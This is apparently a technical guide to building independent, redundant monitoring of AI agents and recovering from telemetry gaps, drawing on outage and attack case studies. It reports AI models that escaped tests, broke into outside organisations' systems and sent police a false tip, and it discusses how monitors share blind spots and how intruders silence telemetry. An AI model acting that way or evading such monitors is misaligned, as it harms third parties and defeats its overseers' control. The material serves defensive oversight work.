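| Underlying model | Which AI model reads the records? | Developer A's model | Developer B's model |

The two monitors match on network, identity and staff. An answer of "don't know" also counts as a match. Where the answers differ, the reader should trace each one a step further, because two cloud providers may depend on the same address-lookup service and two network carriers may rent space in the same cable. For every match, somebody should write down which single event would stop both monitors, then either remove the match or formally accept it.

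A shared time source can stop two monitors while every machine is running, because a wrong clock can make valid security certificates appear expired and push new records outside the period that an alarm rule searches. Sharing staff is also a risk, because an engineer who misunderstands a setting will probably get it wrong in both monitors.

Sharing software between two monitors is less dangerous if nothing triggers the same fault in both at once. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes a software common-cause failure as needing both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism. For example, the shared cause could be an identical bug, and the coupling mechanism could be an update that reaches both monitors at the same time or a malformed record that both read. A company that cannot avoid a common supplier can still update one monitor a week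 before the other.

Commissioning two separate programs doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently. *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program, assumes that the teams will make different mistakes. But *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which separately written versions had strongly correlated failures, and notes that programmers tend to misread an ambiguous specification in the same way. AI-written programs have the same problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers twelve models and 224 problems. It reports that groups of three programs achieved only 43 per cent of the reliability gain that independent failures would give, and less than 30 per cent when one model wrote all the versions. Two monitoring teams that start from the same list of dangerous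 behaviours are likely to leave the same gaps.

### Monitors built on different models

Two AI monitors can differ on every other item in the checklist and still miss the same harmful actions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. On one set of 400 answer pairs, each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Using models from different developers made little difference. Across six leading models, the correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different developers and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models.

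If two monitors miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of harmful actions and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ √[ *m*₁(1 − *m*₁) *m*₂(1 − *m*₂) ]

Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of the actions they should catch. If their misses are independent, 1 per cent of those actions get past both. If their misses have a correlation (ρ) of 0.56, 6 per cent get past both. The second monitor then catches four of every ten actions that the first misses, instead of nine.

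A weaker model can be a better second monitor if it is less similar to the first. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The small models were wrong about a third of the time. If the second monitor misses 34 per cent of harmful actions but the correlation is 0.07, only 4.4 per cent get past both monitors. However, a model that is also wrong about a third of harmless transcripts would raise 3,400 false alarms for every 10,000, so it would need a narrow task or a filter on its alarms.

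Majority voting among the models has mixed results. On the 400 pairs, the three leading models alone were right 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with 91.5 per cent for a mixed group of eleven. On a set of pairs about safety, the mixed group did better, at 71.3 per cent against 68.0. These figures all come from comparing answers, and Hossain and colleagues did not test how well the models catch harmful agents, where the correlations may differ.

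Agreement between many models is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families, some of them now old, whether one sentence followed from another. Their nine votes provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected of equally accurate judges whose errors were independent. An operator should not treat "normal" reports from several AI monitors as independent confirmations.

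Monitors built on better models may be more likely to miss the same problems. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models and found more shared errors among those with the same developer or architecture, and also among the more accurate ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capability rises. Upgrading both monitors to the newest models can therefore improve each one while reducing what the second adds. A fixed rule in ordinary software, such as an alarm for any contact with an unapproved address, has different weaknesses from a language model and takes very little computing power.

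### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

On 11 December 2024 an attempt to improve monitoring disrupted all of OpenAI's services for more than four hours. OpenAI runs them with Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across groups of machines called clusters, each administered by a control plane. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, a new telemetry service made every machine send resource-intensive requests to its cluster's control plane. In the largest clusters thousands of machines did so at once, and the control plane failed under the load.

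The data plane was supposed to keep running without the control plane, but programs found each other through DNS, the address-lookup service, which depended on the control plane. Stored addresses kept everything working for a while and hid the problem, so the change had reached every cluster before the damage was clear. An earlier test had found nothing because the test cluster was too small.

Alerts fired at 15:13 Pacific time, three minutes before customers noticed anything, and engineers identified the cause at 15:16. They could not remove the faulty service because doing so required the overloaded control plane. They tried to lower the load by shrinking clusters, blocking administrative requests and adding capacity at the same time. The first cluster recovered at 16:36, 80 minutes after they identified the cause, and the last at 19:38.

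The engineers could still see the system but could not act on it. A checklist for two monitors should therefore also be applied to the route staff would use to make repairs or stop an agent. OpenAI planned to add emergency access to the control plane that would work under any load, and to make the data plane less dependent on the control plane.

The outage also shows that adding monitors can be risky. Telemetry software runs on almost every machine, so one bad setting can affect all of them. If a second monitor installs its own program on the same machines, that program could cause the kind of outage it is meant to observe. Monitoring from outside the machines avoids this risk.

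### The Rogers outage of 8 July 2022

OpenAI's engineers found the cause of their outage in minutes, but Rogers, a Canadian telephone and internet company, took about 14 hours to find the cause of its own. Early on 8 July 2022, Rogers staff removed a filter from some of the company's routers, the devices that direct network traffic. A flood of routing data then overwhelmed the routers at the core of the network, which began to fail within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, many for about a day.

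Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for Canada's telecommunications regulator, describes how Rogers also lost its tools for repair. The management network that staff used to examine and fix equipment remotely relied on the same core. The operations centre had no backup link from another carrier. Most staff used Rogers phones, so they couldn't call each other either.

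Rogers had to send people to its sites. Staff reached the operations centre two hours and seven minutes after the outage began, and the company dispatched SIM cards from other carriers to remote sites nearly five hours after it began. Engineers initially had no access to the failed routers' error logs. They had also made several changes that night and first suspected the wrong one, so it is unclear how much of the 14 hours a separate management network would have saved.

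Afterwards Rogers built a management network with its own equipment at every level, bought links from other carriers for its operations centre and other critical sites, and gave its incident teams backup communications. Xona Partners judged the measures satisfactory and suggested adding satellite links. In its *Assessment of Rogers' measures to improve reliability*, the regulator (CRTC) still required a report by July 2025 on whether the measures continued to work. This is sensible because later changes can reconnect networks that engineers had separated.

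A separate management network is also far cheaper than duplicating the service itself, because it only has to carry logs and commands. Rogers' *Responses to new RFIs* (2022) put the capital cost of separating its wireless and wireline cores, which limits how many customers one fault can affect, at $261 million.

### The Polish wind and solar farms

A backup link, which Rogers lacked, would not have helped grid operators in Poland on 29 December 2025. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms that left regional grid operators unable to monitor or control the farms remotely. The farms kept generating electricity, and the national grid remained stable. CERT Polska adds that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid.

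The substations that connected such farms to the grid had a main link and a backup link through a cellular router. Both carried data from the substation's field unit, so neither had anything to carry once the attacker had damaged that unit. The "data" row of the checklist would show this single source, although a network diagram would show two routes.

The farms also shared weaknesses. Many devices still had the manufacturer's default password, and CERT Polska reports that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts across sites. If thirty sites share a login, an attacker who obtains it may be able to disable all of them. Many sites had divided their internal networks into segments, but a single firewall controlled the divisions and the attacker had administrator rights on it. Segmentation of this kind protects better against accidents than against an attacker who can change the firewall's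 settings.

### Six ways to keep an independent view

| Design | What it sees | What it misses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate management network | Device status and error logs while the main network is down | False reports from a compromised device | Duplicate equipment, links and upkeep |
| One-way data link | Whatever the sending side exports | Lost records, and data falsified before sending | Special hardware, and no repairs through the link |
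| Sensor wired to the process | The actual voltage, pressure or level | Causes, and actions with no physical effect | Installation, calibration and a separate display |
| Network observation outside the host | Which machines communicated, when and how much | Encrypted content, and activity inside one machine | Storage, and staff who can interpret traffic |
| Provider-side records | Logins, model calls or connections that pass through the provider | Local activity | Contract terms, longer retention and delay |
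| People sent to look | The state of the equipment in front of them | Everything between visits | Travel, and staff on call |

Engineers build a **separate management network** by connecting each device's maintenance port to a second set of switches with their own power and a link from another carrier. They also keep a few emergency accounts on the devices, because the central login service may be down too. Staff should use the network for some routine work, or they may discover its faults only in an emergency.

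A **one-way data link**, or data diode, has no return path, so an intruder on the monitoring side cannot use it to reach the monitored system. It usually has a light transmitter on the monitored side and a receiver on the other. A program on the monitored side collects records and sends them across, and a second program passes them to the monitor. Because the receiver cannot request a missing record, the sender should number every record and send it twice. If each copy had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being lost, both copies would be lost for only one record in 100 million. In practice, losses come in bursts, so the sender should wait a few seconds before sending the second copy.

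A sensor wired to the process needs its own power supply and a display that bypasses the main controller. Software or an operator can then compare its reading with the one the main system reports. If each sensor's error has a standard deviation of 1 per cent, the difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of 1.4 per cent. With normally distributed errors and one comparison a minute, an alarm set at a difference of 4.2 per cent would give about four false alarms a day, and one set at 5.7 per cent would give about one every 11 days. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *ICS ATT&CK Changelog* recommends comparing control messages with such out-of-band process data to find unauthorised commands.

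Physical readings can still be falsely reassuring. In two of the Polish cases, the attacker also disabled protection relays, which isolate electrical faults. An independent meter would have shown normal generation, but not that part of the protection was gone. For AI agents, a group of machines' electricity use can show that they are still computing after a stop command, but not what they are computing.

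**Network observation outside the host** uses a splitter in the cable, or a switch that copies traffic to a separate recorder. A program on the watched machine cannot turn the recorder off. These recordings helped explain another Polish incident, at a combined heat and power plant that supplies about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the recordings showed somebody scanning the plant's network on 21 December, eight days before the attack. They could have served as a warning if someone had been looking for such scans.

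**Provider-side records** supplied another part of that explanation. The attacker had damaged or reset the devices along the route, so investigators used the mobile operator's logs to work out how the attacker had moved between sites. For an AI agent, the cloud company may hold similar records, in addition to the model provider's copies of calls. The customer should find out beforehand how long the provider keeps them, who may request them and how long a request takes. These records don't help if the provider itself is down, and records that take two days to arrive are useful for an investigation but too late for an alarm.

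People sent to check sites need directions, keys and a phone that works without the failed network. If each of 30 sites takes two hours, including travel, five teams need 12 hours to visit them all. The company should therefore decide the order beforehand, starting with sites where an unnoticed fault could injure someone. Technicians should read the equipment's own gauges, since a local screen may show the same false values as the control room.

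An organisation seldom needs all six. The invented company could run its second monitor on the gateway log, give it a separate login and a different on-call team, and arrange access to its model provider's records. Those changes would remove two of the three matches in the checklist, and sending the second monitor's records and alarms over a mobile link would remove the third.

### The second channel as a second target

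MITRE's *Out-of-Band Communications Channel* (2019) advises operators to have a second channel for monitoring and controlling a process, using different systems and technologies, such as a mobile data network, so that one fault is less likely to stop both channels. It also suggests checking the main channel's data against the second channel's, sending alarms by another route, and having field technicians report readings by radio or phone.

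The Polish grid operators had a private mobile network for exchanging data with substations, and an attacker used it to reach a heat and power plant. The attacker entered the network from a wind farm's backup router, found a controller at the plant that was also connected to it, and went on to the plant's control systems. On 29 December the attack shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. The plant's operators restored both quickly, and no customers lost heat or electricity.

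CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route. The network's settings allowed any connected device to contact any other, and the team's survey found that such settings were common in Poland. The backup channel connected two sites that otherwise had no reason to communicate. MITRE last revised its advice in May 2026, three months before CERT Polska published these findings, and the advice gives more detail on how channels fail than on how an intruder might use them.

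The objection that a second channel adds security risk is sound, but the size of the risk depends on what the channel can carry. If an intruder has a 2 per cent chance a year of breaking in through each of two networks, and either leads to the control system, the combined chance is almost 4 per cent. A second monitor may also hold another copy of sensitive transcripts that could be stolen. But a one-way link that only sends readings out adds little risk to the process itself, because it doesn't give intruders another way in. It still provides most of the benefit if operators only need to see what the system is doing.

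Staff need access to the system to repair it, as the OpenAI and Rogers outages showed. They can leave that access disconnected until a named person switches it on, which adds a few minutes in an emergency, and any use of an emergency account should raise an alarm. For private mobile networks, CERT Polska recommends preventing connected devices from contacting each other, allowing only the connections that the work requires, and monitoring the traffic for anything else. An organisation that cannot check the network's security settings should trust it no more than the public internet.

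## Investigating a gap and restoring trust in the monitor

Once fallback monitoring is running, staff can investigate what caused the gap and what happened during it. One person should save the records still in buffers while another works out when the gap began and ended.

### Saving the buffers

Many collection programs keep unsent records in a buffer on the machine. A buffer of size *B* that fills at a rate *r* starts to lose records after a time

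*B* / *r*

A 2-gigabyte buffer that receives 50 megabytes an hour fills in 40 hours, so staff who notice the gap after 30 hours have ten hours left to copy the records. Once full, a circular buffer overwrites its oldest records, which come from the beginning of the gap and are the most likely to explain it. A buffer held only in memory disappears when the program restarts, so staff should copy what they can before restarting anything.

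Other stores that might help, such as firewall logs, also delete old records automatically, so somebody should suspend that deletion. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes clients who searched for a log for three days before finding that they had never stored it. Her firm investigates incidents, so she mostly meets companies already in trouble. An up-to-date source register would still spare them that search if it listed where each log is and how long it is kept.

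### Limits of the gap and the failed stage

The gap starts between the event time of the last record that arrived and that of the first one missing. Investigators can place the start to within a minute if the system sends a heartbeat every minute. If it sends only two records an hour, they may be unsure by half an hour or more, and should measure the gap from the last confirmed record. The gap ends when the record counts are complete again, which can be much later than the first new record.

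Knowing exactly when a gap began and ended helps everyone who relied on the monitor. The security company WatchGuard monitors its customers' Microsoft 365 telemetry. Its *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026) dates a partial loss from 15:00 UTC on 24 January to 23:30 UTC on 26 January. A customer could search its own records from those 56.5 hours and check the built-in Microsoft alerts, which had kept working. Start and end times are less useful if only some records were lost. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, lost about 55 per cent of its customers' logs over roughly 3.5 hours (Cloudflare, 2024), and a customer can't work out from the times alone which records are missing.

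To find the stage that failed, investigators can follow one record along the path from machine to operator. If the break is complete, they should start in the middle, because each check then halves the number of suspects and three checks are enough for seven stages. A partial loss needs counts instead. These are for one hour of an invented source:

| Point on the path | Records |
|---|---|
| Written on the machine | 12,000 |
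| Picked up by the local collector | 12,000 |
| Received at the central point | 7,900 |
| Stored after parsing | 7,900 |
| Read by the AI monitor | 7,900 |

The collector or the network behind it lost 4,100 records, and nobody needs to examine the parser.

Trial repairs can take days even when the team is looking at the right stage. In August 2023 the British Ministry of Justice (2023) was losing log records in Fluent Bit, a program that collects and forwards them. Its engineers upgraded the program on 4 August and gave it a bigger memory buffer on 7 August. They got the logs back only on 10 August, after they made Fluent Bit write its overflow to disk and send smaller blocks. They had also found that the latest version used different rules for dropping blocks of records. Because each attempt changes the system being investigated, the team should record exactly when it makes each one, as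 the Ministry's engineers did.

### Planned changes, neighbours and the last minutes

Many gaps begin with maintenance or a software release. Investigators should check the changes made around the start of the gap, which may have begun months before anybody noticed it. MITRE's *Detection of Defense Impairment through Disabled or Modified Tools across OS Platforms* (2025) advises defenders to list the accounts that may stop security services and the addresses that administrators normally use, so they can rule out authorised work. An intruder with an administrator's password will match both lists, so somebody should ask the administrator in person whether he or she made the change, and on which machines.

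Neighbouring sources narrow the search further:

| What is silent | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| One source, while others on the same machine still report | The logging program, its settings, and anyone able to stop it |
| Everything on one machine | The machine or its network connection |
| Every machine behind one collector | The collector |
| One type of record on every machine | A new software version, the parser or a shared setting |

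If somebody caused the gap, the most useful records are those from the minutes just before it, which have usually arrived already. The signs MITRE lists include stopped security services, commands run with administrator rights, changed logging settings and cloud commands that switch off monitoring. For an AI agent, investigators should also read the end of the last transcript, where they may find refused permissions or a plan that mentions the logging service.

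### Why context changes the odds

Most silences are faults, because machines restart and networks drop every day, while attacks on telemetry are rare. The numbers below are invented, and a company should replace them with counts from its own incident records. Suppose it has 200 innocent silences a day and 0.1 hostile ones, or one every ten days. Suppose also that a security alert on the same machine comes shortly before 1 per cent of the innocent silences and 90 per cent of the hostile ones. The chance that a silence after an alert is hostile is then

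(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 200) = 0.09 / 2.09

| Silences | Innocent, per day | Hostile, per day | Chance that one is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 0.1 | 1 in 2,000 |
| After an alert | 2 | 0.09 | 1 in 23 |
| With no alert before | 198 | 0.01 | 1 in 20,000 |

Two silences a day follow an alert. Staff could examine both in about an hour and would find nine out of ten hostile silences. Even among these, only 1 in 23 is hostile, so an investigator should not assume an attack. But that is over 4 per cent, well above the 0.8 per cent at which stopping the agent became the cheapest choice in the earlier cost example.

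Elastic publishes a detection rule based on this principle, "Elastic Defend Alert Followed by Telemetry Loss". Elastic Defend is the company's software for protecting individual machines. Every five minutes, the rule checks for machines that raised an alert and then sent no ordinary records, such as those of programs, files or network connections, in the next ten minutes. Elastic rates the rule's severity as high and its noise as medium.

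The false positives Elastic lists are reboots and shutdowns, lost network connections, upgrades or restarts of the program, crashes, and maintenance work. Its investigation guide, which Elastic says it made with generative AI and then reviewed, covers the original alert, the machine's uptime and reboot history, the program's health, and whether other machines show the same pattern. Uptime can quickly rule out a reboot. If the machine has been running for 30 days, a reboot can't explain a silence that began this morning.

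Each innocent explanation that staff can rule out makes the remaining silences more likely to be hostile. If the maintenance calendar accounts for half of the innocent silences after an alert, the chance that one of the rest is hostile rises from 1 in 23 to 1 in 12. The chance falls if alerts themselves lead to silences, as when a responder restarts or disconnects a suspicious machine. If this raises the share of alerts followed by an innocent silence from 1 to 5 per cent, only about 1 silence in 112 after an alert is hostile. Responders should therefore record their actions where they are available to the rule or to the person reading its output.

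The rule triggers only if the sensor sends nothing for the full ten minutes, so a single ordinary record prevents an alarm, and an intruder who disables only part of the sensor may go unnoticed. The rule also fails if the first alert never arrives. For AI agents, a team could write a similar rule that triggers when an agent's transcripts stop after it is refused a permission or flagged by the monitor.

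### OpenAI's missing audit logs

A gap can last for months if the same fault, or a second one, also affects the alarm that should reveal it. OpenAI (2026) describes such a gap in the audit logs of its API Platform, which companies use to build on its models. These logs record administrative changes, such as new keys, new users and altered rate limits.

In November 2025 OpenAI split one large service into several smaller ones. One of them needed an environment variable, a value set outside the program, to publish audit logs, and nobody set it correctly. The service kept handling requests, but its audit events were dropped. OpenAI's existing alerts should have caught the errors, but an unrelated fault in the publishing path had disrupted that monitoring. An alarm on event volume might still have caught the drop, but OpenAI didn't have one.

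Customers noticed the gap before OpenAI did. OpenAI opened an incident at 16:47 Pacific time on 19 February 2026, about three months after the migration. Its engineers found log entries about failed attempts to write to Kafka, the system that carries the records, and traced them to the missing setting. They deployed a fix at 19:04.

Getting the old records back was much harder. On 20 February OpenAI asked Microsoft's Azure team for detailed histories of database changes, but Azure had none. OpenAI's own system for copying database changes had not stored all of them. Two days later the company began a backfill, restoring missing records from other data, but it could recover only some of them.

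The loss affected 18 event types. For six of them, all of which record updates, OpenAI could reconstruct only the latest change to each item. If somebody expanded a key's permissions in December and reduced them in January, the restored log would contain only the January change.

The restored events also lack the actor field, which identified the user or key behind a change, and details such as the network address. OpenAI had no other copy of that information, so it is permanently lost. An investigator can learn that a key was created in December but not whether an employee, an automated account or an intruder created it. Of the invented company's three alarms that depended on the identity log, the one for keys used by the wrong agent would be the hardest to re-run on records like these.

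OpenAI has since made publishing errors visible in its metrics and added checks for unexpected drops in each type of event. It is also adding actor details to its database objects, so that a second copy exists next time. It advised customers to consult their own identity and change records for the period, which is sound advice but possible only for those who already kept such records.

### Microsoft's lost security logs

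Microsoft detected a similar loss within days but still could not prevent permanent damage. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* (2024), the fault began around 23:00 UTC on 2 September 2024 and Microsoft detected it on 5 September. Two weeks later, its engineers began periodically restarting the affected programs or servers as a workaround, which only partly worked.

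Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer's security logs for a month* quotes the technical explanation from Microsoft's review. A change meant to address a limit in the logging service caused a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for one another and none can continue. The deadlock stopped Microsoft's monitoring agents (here ordinary programs, not AI) from uploading records, but they kept collecting them in a cache on the machine. Restarting an agent let it upload whatever its cache still held. If the cache had filled up before the restart, the agent had permanently overwritten the oldest records, so earlier restarts would have saved more.

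The affected records included sign-in logs from Entra (Microsoft's identity service) and data for Sentinel (its security monitoring product). Customers may therefore have lost both the evidence of any intrusion and the alert about it. Microsoft told customers that no security compromise had caused the fault.

The estimated dates of the gap also changed. The customer notice that Business Insider saw gave 2 to 19 September, but the later review moved the end date to 3 October for some services. Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* (2024) lists separate dates for each service, such as 8 to 27 September for a code-signing service and 14 to 29 September for virtual desktops. An investigator who used the same dates for every service would have trusted some incomplete logs.

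Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it had rolled back a service change and informed all affected customers. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said he knew of at least two companies that were missing data and had not been notified. Mitiga, which sells log storage, advises customers to look for gaps in their own records whether or not Microsoft has contacted them. They can do this without buying anything by comparing their September record counts with August's.

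OpenAI took about three months to notice its loss of telemetry and a little over two hours to repair it. Microsoft noticed its loss in three days but took weeks to repair it. A company should measure both the time to notice and the time to repair, because the records it can still recover depend on the total.

### Reconstructing the blind period

Secondary sources can answer some of the questions that the missing log would have answered. If the invented company lost its identity log for an afternoon, its investigators might use these:

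| Question | Secondary source | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which accounts and keys are new? | The account database, compared with the last backup | Keys that somebody created and deleted in between |
| Who created them? | Approval tickets and the network gateway log | Changes without a ticket, made from a shared machine |
| What did anyone do with them? | Logs of the services that the keys open | Activity in services that keep no log |
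| Did data leave the company? | The network gateway log | The content, if it was encrypted |

A secondary source is useful only if it does not depend on the missing records. Microsoft's code-signing service undercharged its customers during the incident because signing records had disappeared, so a customer who used the bill to work out how many signatures were missing would have undercounted too.

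Investigators should label every restored record as either an original that arrived late or a reconstruction, and list its missing fields. Otherwise, someone may later read an empty actor field as proof that no person was involved. Investigators should add reconstructions as new entries and leave the old log unchanged, especially if it is tamper-evident.

The remaining time should appear as "unknown", not as "no alarms". A monthly report could state that the monitor raised no alarms in 717 of 720 hours and that three hours are unknown. The wording matters more as the gap gets longer. If harmful actions happen at random at a rate λ, the chance of at least one during a gap of length *t* is

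1 − exp(−λ*t*)

If harmful actions occur on average once every five weeks, an invented rate, the probability that a three-hour gap contains one is about 0.4 per cent. The probability rises to 90 per cent for a gap of 81 days, the time from the end of November to OpenAI's discovery in February. The formula greatly underestimates the probability if somebody caused the gap on purpose.

The software must also treat the blind period as "unknown". Engineers should exclude that period from any data a monitor learns from. Otherwise, a baseline that includes three months with no recorded new keys will cause false alarms when the records return.

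### Running the monitor again

Restored records arrive with old event times, so live rules may skip them. The team should run the monitor over the whole gap in order of event time. The run should include some hours on either side, since an alarm may need one record from before the gap and one from inside it. If a field that a rule needs is missing, the monitor should return "cannot tell" for that rule. Alarms from this run should go to the investigators, because the on-call staff would otherwise receive weeks of old alarms all at once.

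The second run also competes with live monitoring for computing power. If the monitor can process records at *c* times the rate at which they normally arrive, it clears a backlog of *T* hours in

*T* / (*c* − 1)

A 72-hour backlog takes six days to clear at *c* = 1.5 and a day and a half at *c* = 3. If that is too slow, the team can begin with the agents that had the most permissions, and with the last hour before the gap.

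If the original records survive, running the monitor on them again can completely repair a monitoring failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use stopped Anthropic's bioweapon filters from blocking or logging anything on the platforms where about 50,000 people gave feedback on its models. This left no list of suspicious conversations, so anyone who wanted one had to go back to the raw transcripts.

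### Anthropic's retrospective reviews

Complete transcripts don't help until somebody reads them, as Anthropic learned several times in 2026. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. Anthropic had reviewed its own transcripts and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems, with the earliest activity in April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in another company's test environment.

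That review missed a fourth case. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened* (2026), the review covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Anthropic believed Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent to search for transcripts, but the agent missed a set from other tests with internet access. Staff found this set in August while preparing material for METR, and in it they found a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

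According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic also conducted a much larger, two-stage sweep of 481 million transcripts, which flagged 9.2 million (1.9 per cent) for closer review. Using two stages makes a huge archive manageable, but the second stage cannot recover anything the first missed. Anthropic has also engaged METR to investigate, initially for eight weeks.

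On 9 October Anthropic reported further unintended actions, including some on American government websites. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide on 18 July. The model wrote that it remembered seeing somebody who matched a description. According to a White House statement in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Anthropic discovered the government cases in late September.

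| Claude's action | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by the early Opus 4.6 | January | August | About seven months |
| Earliest of the three break-ins disclosed in July | April | July | About three months |
| False tip to the police | 18 July | Late September | About ten weeks |

Anthropic considers the October cases less severe than some earlier ones and describes their real-world impact as minimal. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic told them only in the week of its public report, so they heard one to two weeks after the discovery. Detectives could still have spent hours on a false lead during that time. Investigators should warn outsiders as soon as they have good evidence that an agent affected them, without waiting for the full review. The Trump administration now requires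 AI companies to notify affected parties.

None of these cases was a telemetry loss, since the transcripts existed throughout. But the first review left out tests that Anthropic wrongly believed to be offline. A team that re-examines a blind period should use network records or the scheduler to choose which transcripts to review, not its beliefs about what an agent could do.

### Conditions for leaving fallback

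Once staff decide that they can trust the live monitor again, they can lift the restrictions that made up for its absence. They must separately decide how to handle changes made during the blind period, such as new keys, altered settings and notes in an agent's memory. This second decision can take weeks, and keeping every agent restricted for that long would be far more disruptive than isolating the few things that nobody can explain. Replacing a key of unknown origin takes minutes and is safer than a long debate about who created it.

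For the invented company, the first decision could require that:

- the team knows which stage failed and has repaired it, or has a second monitor on that stage if the cause is still unknown;
- other services with the same software or settings have passed the same check, as OpenAI's did after its repair;
- every source and required field has arrived in full for the agreed time;
- investigators have ruled out a deliberate cut, or have replaced the credentials and machines that an intruder could have used;
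- the monitor has reviewed the restored records, and the named person who approves the return has accepted the periods that remain unknown.

The agreed time depends on how often the fault occurs. If an intermittent fault appears every two days on average, an unrepaired system has a 37 per cent chance of running for two days without it, and about a 1 per cent chance of running for nine. Ten minutes without the fault is therefore poor evidence of a repair, though it is long enough to stop a system from switching back and forth.

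The approver should also record any condition the company waives, the reason for waiving it, and a date to review it. Wityak advises the same for security measures that a company postpones, since regulators treat a reasoned decision more leniently than a known problem that the company forgot.

After a pause, high-risk work can be the last to resume. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still on hold pending manual review or updated monitoring tools.

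A repair can also fail after normal monitoring resumes. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes how Microsoft's tool for building AI agents failed to log certain administrative changes, including changes to an agent's authentication and logging. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reported the problem on 2 September 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by 5 October. Logging later became unreliable again for two of the four event types, and it was still unreliable in March 2026. The team should therefore keep a separate count for each type of record it once lost, and treat a new drop as a return of the old fault until someone shows otherwise.

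## Testing the arrangement and judging whether it is adequate

A team that counts records after a repair will notice if the same fault returns, but may miss a different one. To find out whether it would, the team has to cause harmless losses of telemetry on purpose. The simplest tests can run automatically every hour, while the most demanding requires staff to work for hours without their main monitor.

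### Canary events

A canary event tests the whole path, because its record has to reach the monitor, set off the right alarm and get a person's attention. To test the invented company's alarm for new administrator accounts, a script could create an account that triggers the alarm but nobody can log in to, then delete it ten minutes later. Each of the company's six alarms needs its own canary. The event should also start where real records start, because pasting a fake transcript straight into the monitor skips the five stages before it.

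MITRE recommends periodically verifying that security tools work, for example by confirming that all expected machines check in to the central console. This takes less effort than using a canary, but a check-in shows only that a program is running and connected, as FirstEnergy's frozen alarm process was.

If a company sends a canary every hour and allows five minutes for the alarm, it may take 65 minutes to notice a break. Canaries therefore can't replace heartbeats, but a company can use them to find alarms that no longer fire even when the records arrive.

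An AI monitor that catches 90 per cent of harmful transcripts will miss about one canary in ten even when it works normally. If misses are independent, the chance of three in a row is 1 in 1,000. But identical canaries don't give independent results, because a model tends to treat the same text the same way, so testers should vary the wording.

A canary has to be harmless even if the clean-up fails. Engineers should not set the monitor to ignore events with the canary's name, because an intruder who learned the name could use it to avoid detection. The alarm should fire as usual, and separate software can then check it against a list of planned canaries that the agent cannot read. Canary results also become misleading if engineers keep adjusting the monitor until it catches the canaries, since it may get no better at catching anything else.

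### Removing one source

In a planned cut, a tester blocks one source in the register. The silence alarm should fire within the tolerable delay, the alarms that depend on that source should appear as disabled, and the monitor should return "cannot tell".

The tester should block the records after they leave the machine's logging program, so that the machine keeps a copy. A buffer that takes 40 hours to fill can hold the records from a one-hour cut. A timer should restore the source even if the tester loses contact with it, and any real alert on the same machine should end the test. The tester should avoid cutting a source while an agent does high-risk work that nothing else monitors.

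Real losses are often partial, so some tests should drop three records in ten, delay everything by 25 minutes, repeat the last value or remove a field that an alarm needs. A test can also pass for the wrong reason. If the tester stops the logging program with an administrator's command, an alarm may fire because of the command rather than the missing records, and the team will wrongly conclude that it can detect a loss of telemetry.

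Staff who know the date of a test will watch more closely than usual. Testers should therefore choose times at random, including nights and weekends. A 40-hour working week covers 24 per cent of the week, so tests run in those hours are weak evidence of how the arrangement performs the rest of the time.

Unannounced tests may lead staff to dismiss a real loss of telemetry as another test. If a company makes nine planned cuts for every real loss, staff who assume that a loss is a test will be right 90 per cent of the time. The on-call person should therefore start fallback monitoring before asking a named person outside the team whether a test is under way.

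### Stopping the whole monitor

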